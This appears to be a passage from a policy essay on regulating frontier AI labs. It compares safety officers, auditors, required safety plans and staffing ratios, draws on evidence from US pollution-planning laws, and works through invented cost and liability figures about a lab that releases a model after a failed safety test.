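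A more patient company would appoint an officer who rarely objects. Job protection makes this worse, since a timid officer becomes as hard to remove as a brave one. Requiring a regulator to approve the appointment would help, but under rule B nobody outside the company sees what the officer does afterwards, so the public won't know if the board overrules the officer for a bad reason.

### Auditors who trace the decision

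An auditor who visits once a year might read about the failed test eleven months after the launch. That is too late for this model, but the chief executive knows before the launch that an auditor will look. Industrial plants in Gujarat polluted less once they expected honest audits. A stricter version of rule C would make the lab send the auditor its test log and release decision before launch.

The lab's best defense against the auditor is to put less in writing. Managers can discuss the score by phone, or invite a lawyer to the meeting and claim that the notes are privileged. Evaluators may learn to write "further work recommended" when they mean "don't release this."

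Private interviews can make up for missing paperwork if the auditor chooses the right people. Suppose ten of the 500 safety staff know about the score. If the auditor interviews 40 people chosen at random from all 500, there is about a 57 percent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If all ten are among the 20 people who tested this model, interviewing four of those 20 at random raises the chance to about 96 percent. The auditor therefore needs to know who worked on what, and the staff need enough job protection to answer honestly.

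### A required plan instead of a required headcount

Rule D belongs to a family of regulations that require companies to study their own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, carry it out. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this family from two more familiar kinds. One requires a particular method or piece of equipment, which is roughly what a staffing ratio does. The other limits the harm itself, for example by setting a maximum level of pollution.

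US meat processors, for example, must identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, and decide in advance what to do if they exceed it. Coglianese and Lazer think that required planning makes the most sense when regulators can't easily measure the harm and companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one method to suit them all. Both conditions fit frontier AI well, since nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly and a good test for one model may be useless for the next.

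ARI's blueprint is a detailed version of rule D. Each developer would publish a plan that states its danger thresholds and when it would stop work, and would name an officer responsible for carrying out the plan. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows the plan and whether the plan is good enough. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a release for 72 hours, or longer if they asked a court to extend the order. Complying with the plan would not protect the developer from lawsuits.

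Under such a law, the 20 percent limit would be in the lab's plan, and releasing the model at 31 percent would be a violation. But the lab would probably have evaded the law a year earlier, when it wrote the plan. It could have set the limit at 40 percent, promised only "appropriate measures", or left out the pathogen test. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies have little reason to list a hazard that inspectors won't find on their own, especially if it is expensive to fix. Minimum standards for plans would rule out the vague promise, and outside evaluators who choose their own tests could find the hazard the lab left out.

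That depends on having inspectors who can judge a plan. When the US introduced planning rules for food, the Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors reviewed only the paperwork. Three years in, most processors' plans still broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors at every meat plant continuously, but they generally lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans, and officials at its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review them all.

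An AI regulator would compete with the labs for qualified inspectors. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a government-supervised industry body, like the ones that police stockbrokers, partly because it could pay market wages. The labs would fund it and hold seats on its board, which would create the same conflict of interest that made Gujarat's old audits unreliable.

### What pollution planning laws achieved

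The best evidence on required planning comes from US laws on toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed one in 1989, which industry accepted to avoid outright bans, according to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006). Plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyze how they use them and write a plan to use less, but they don't have to carry out the plan. Even so, about 80 percent of plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

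Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007) tested their effect in *Are management-based regulations effective?* by following just over 31,000 plants over time. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source instead of treating it afterwards. Citing a related book chapter by Bennear, Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants under the laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

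A separate study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and estimated that state pollution-prevention programs lowered releases by 11 to 15 percent a year. Neither figure shows how long a planning law's effect lasts. It could well fade, because a plant will probably find the cheapest improvements when it writes its first plan.

These results are encouraging for laws that required only paperwork. But states chose whether to pass them, so plants in the states that did may have faced other pressure to clean up. *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, which studied plants owned by large US companies from 1991 to 2001, found that required planning had more effect at plants that already had experience in preventing pollution. A planning law for AI might likewise have the most effect at labs that already plan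 carefully.

A bigger problem is that using fewer chemicals often saves money, while delaying a model costs money. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, M is what the company gains by carrying out its plan, and P is the penalty it expects if it doesn't. The company carries out the plan only if M is greater than −P. If M is positive, as it was for many of the Massachusetts projects, the government only has to get the company to look for savings. For the lab, M is −$200 million, so the expected penalty has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation falls far short.

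Liability could make up the difference, but not reliably. Suppose the failed test means a 1 percent chance that the model causes $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, which easily justifies the delay. But if victims could prove the model's role only one time in four, the lab would expect to pay $125 million, and releasing the model would be cheaper than waiting. A company also can't pay more than it has, so liability is weakest against the worst disasters. Rule D therefore needs someone who can block the release. An emergency order may not be enough, because under ARI's proposal courts would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and one bad score might not meet that standard.

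Coglianese and Nash report similar doubts from a workshop of researchers and officials. Many participants thought the largest environmental gains required big investments or a different business strategy, and that planning rules alone wouldn't produce either. In a later review, *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese concluded that flexible approaches "can sometimes work, to some degree". Planning rules for chemical accidents are a closer match to AI than those for routine pollution, but TRB's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a US National Academies report, notes that rules against rare catastrophes are inherently hard to evaluate.

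### Measuring whether anyone listened

Rules B, C and D work better if outsiders can tell whether safety staff influence decisions. A lab could report five numbers, though each can mislead.

| Indicator | What it might show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objections recorded | Staff speak up | A low number can mean fear or early fixes, and a high one can mean trivial complaints |
| Share of objections that changed a decision | Managers listen | Staff may raise only the objections they expect to win |
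| Time from finding to action | Managers treat problems as urgent | A quick patch may improve the score without removing the danger |
| Times managers overruled safety staff, with written reasons | Managers disagree openly | Zero can mean agreement, or that staff back down first |
| Turnover of safety staff | Staff trust the company | Unhappy staff may stay for their shares, and contented ones may leave for better pay |

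The number of objections is probably the easiest figure to misread. Suppose two labs each have 40 serious problems in a year. In the first, evaluators work with engineers from the start and get 36 problems fixed before anyone objects. They formally object to the other four, and managers fix three. In the second, evaluators are afraid to speak up about 36 problems and formally object to the other four, and managers again fix three. Both labs report four objections and a 75 percent success rate, but the first releases its models with one serious problem and the second with 37.

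An outside evaluator could tell the two labs apart. If its tests catch half of the remaining problems, it would expect to find about 18 at the second lab and at most one at the first. The number of objections is therefore much more informative when combined with independent tests of the finished models.

The share of successful objections is also a weak measure because it counts every objection equally. A lab that accepts 19 requests to reword a report and rejects one request to stop a release has a 95 percent success rate. Auditors could avoid this by counting only objections that would have delayed a release or cost the lab more than a set amount.

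Lab staff would also change their behavior once a regulator used these numbers. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring can raise or lower the pollution factories report, depending on whether the regulator can verify the reports. Similarly, a lab might start recording problems it used to ignore, or it might ask staff to raise them in conversation instead of in writing. The five numbers can help an auditor decide where to look, but a law that set a target for any of them would encourage labs to game it.

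### What a ratio costs

The example lab needs 367 more safety staff to reach 10 percent by hiring. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay, shares and overheads, that is about $184 million. Giving each of them $600,000 worth of AI would add $220 million, for a total of about $404 million a year.

This is a lot of money for people who may have little to do, but it isn't much compared with the harm they might prevent. With the invented figures above, one dangerous release has an expected cost of $500 million, so society would benefit from hiring the new staff if they prevented one such release a year. The lab would also spend less if it transferred some of them from other teams.

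A ratio would be harder on small companies. One with 300 employees, ten of them in safety, would have to hire 23 more, at a cost of $11.5 million a year, not counting any AI they used. The usual answer is to exempt such companies. ARI's blueprint covers only developers that meet the compute threshold in California's law and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Those thresholds make more sense than one based on headcount, because a small team with enough chips can build a dangerous model. But as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so ARI wants regulators to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a measure of what models can do.

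The ratio would also go out of date, as US fuel economy standards did. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes how the government required cars to reach 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985 and then set no new requirements until the early 2000s. Manufacturers kept improving their engines but used the gains to make vehicles bigger and faster. They also redesigned large cars to qualify as light trucks, which had a lower standard, and so sold far more SUVs. AI labs that relabel their staff to meet the ratio would be doing something similar, and relabeling staff is much easier than redesigning cars.

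Regular reviews are the obvious remedy, but a legislature should decide in advance whether reviews can lower the required headcount. ARI proposes that safety standards never fall below the level already set, but it would let regulators relax technical requirements if the public stayed equally safe. A staffing minimum needs at least that much flexibility because AI agents may take over much of the work. A regulator could allow a lower headcount if outside tests found no more faults than before.

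Labs might also treat the minimum as a maximum. In the fuel economy case, actual mileage closely followed the legal standard, and uniform standards generally give companies no reason to exceed them. A lab with 12 percent safety staff might cut back to 10 once the law required only 10. For now, this is a stronger objection to a low minimum than to a high one. If the industry average is near 3.4 percent, few labs would have much to cut under a 10 percent rule, but a 3 percent rule could give some of them an excuse to shrink their safety teams.

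Letting labs that exceed a required staffing ratio sell their surplus as credits, as environmental regulators sometimes let companies do, would be a bad idea. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but extra safety researchers at one lab don't make a competitor's model any safer. The lab most eager to buy credits would also probably be the one that most needed the staff.

Rule D has these problems too. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe guessed that paperwork for the federal chemical accident rule took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year, although that is only about seven hours for each of the 15,000 or so plants it covers. Labs could also write plans that barely meet the minimum standard. To address this, ARI proposes letting regulators raise the standard for everyone after one developer shows that a stronger measure works.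 This would keep the minimum up to date, but it might also make a lab reluctant to show the regulator how much more it could do.
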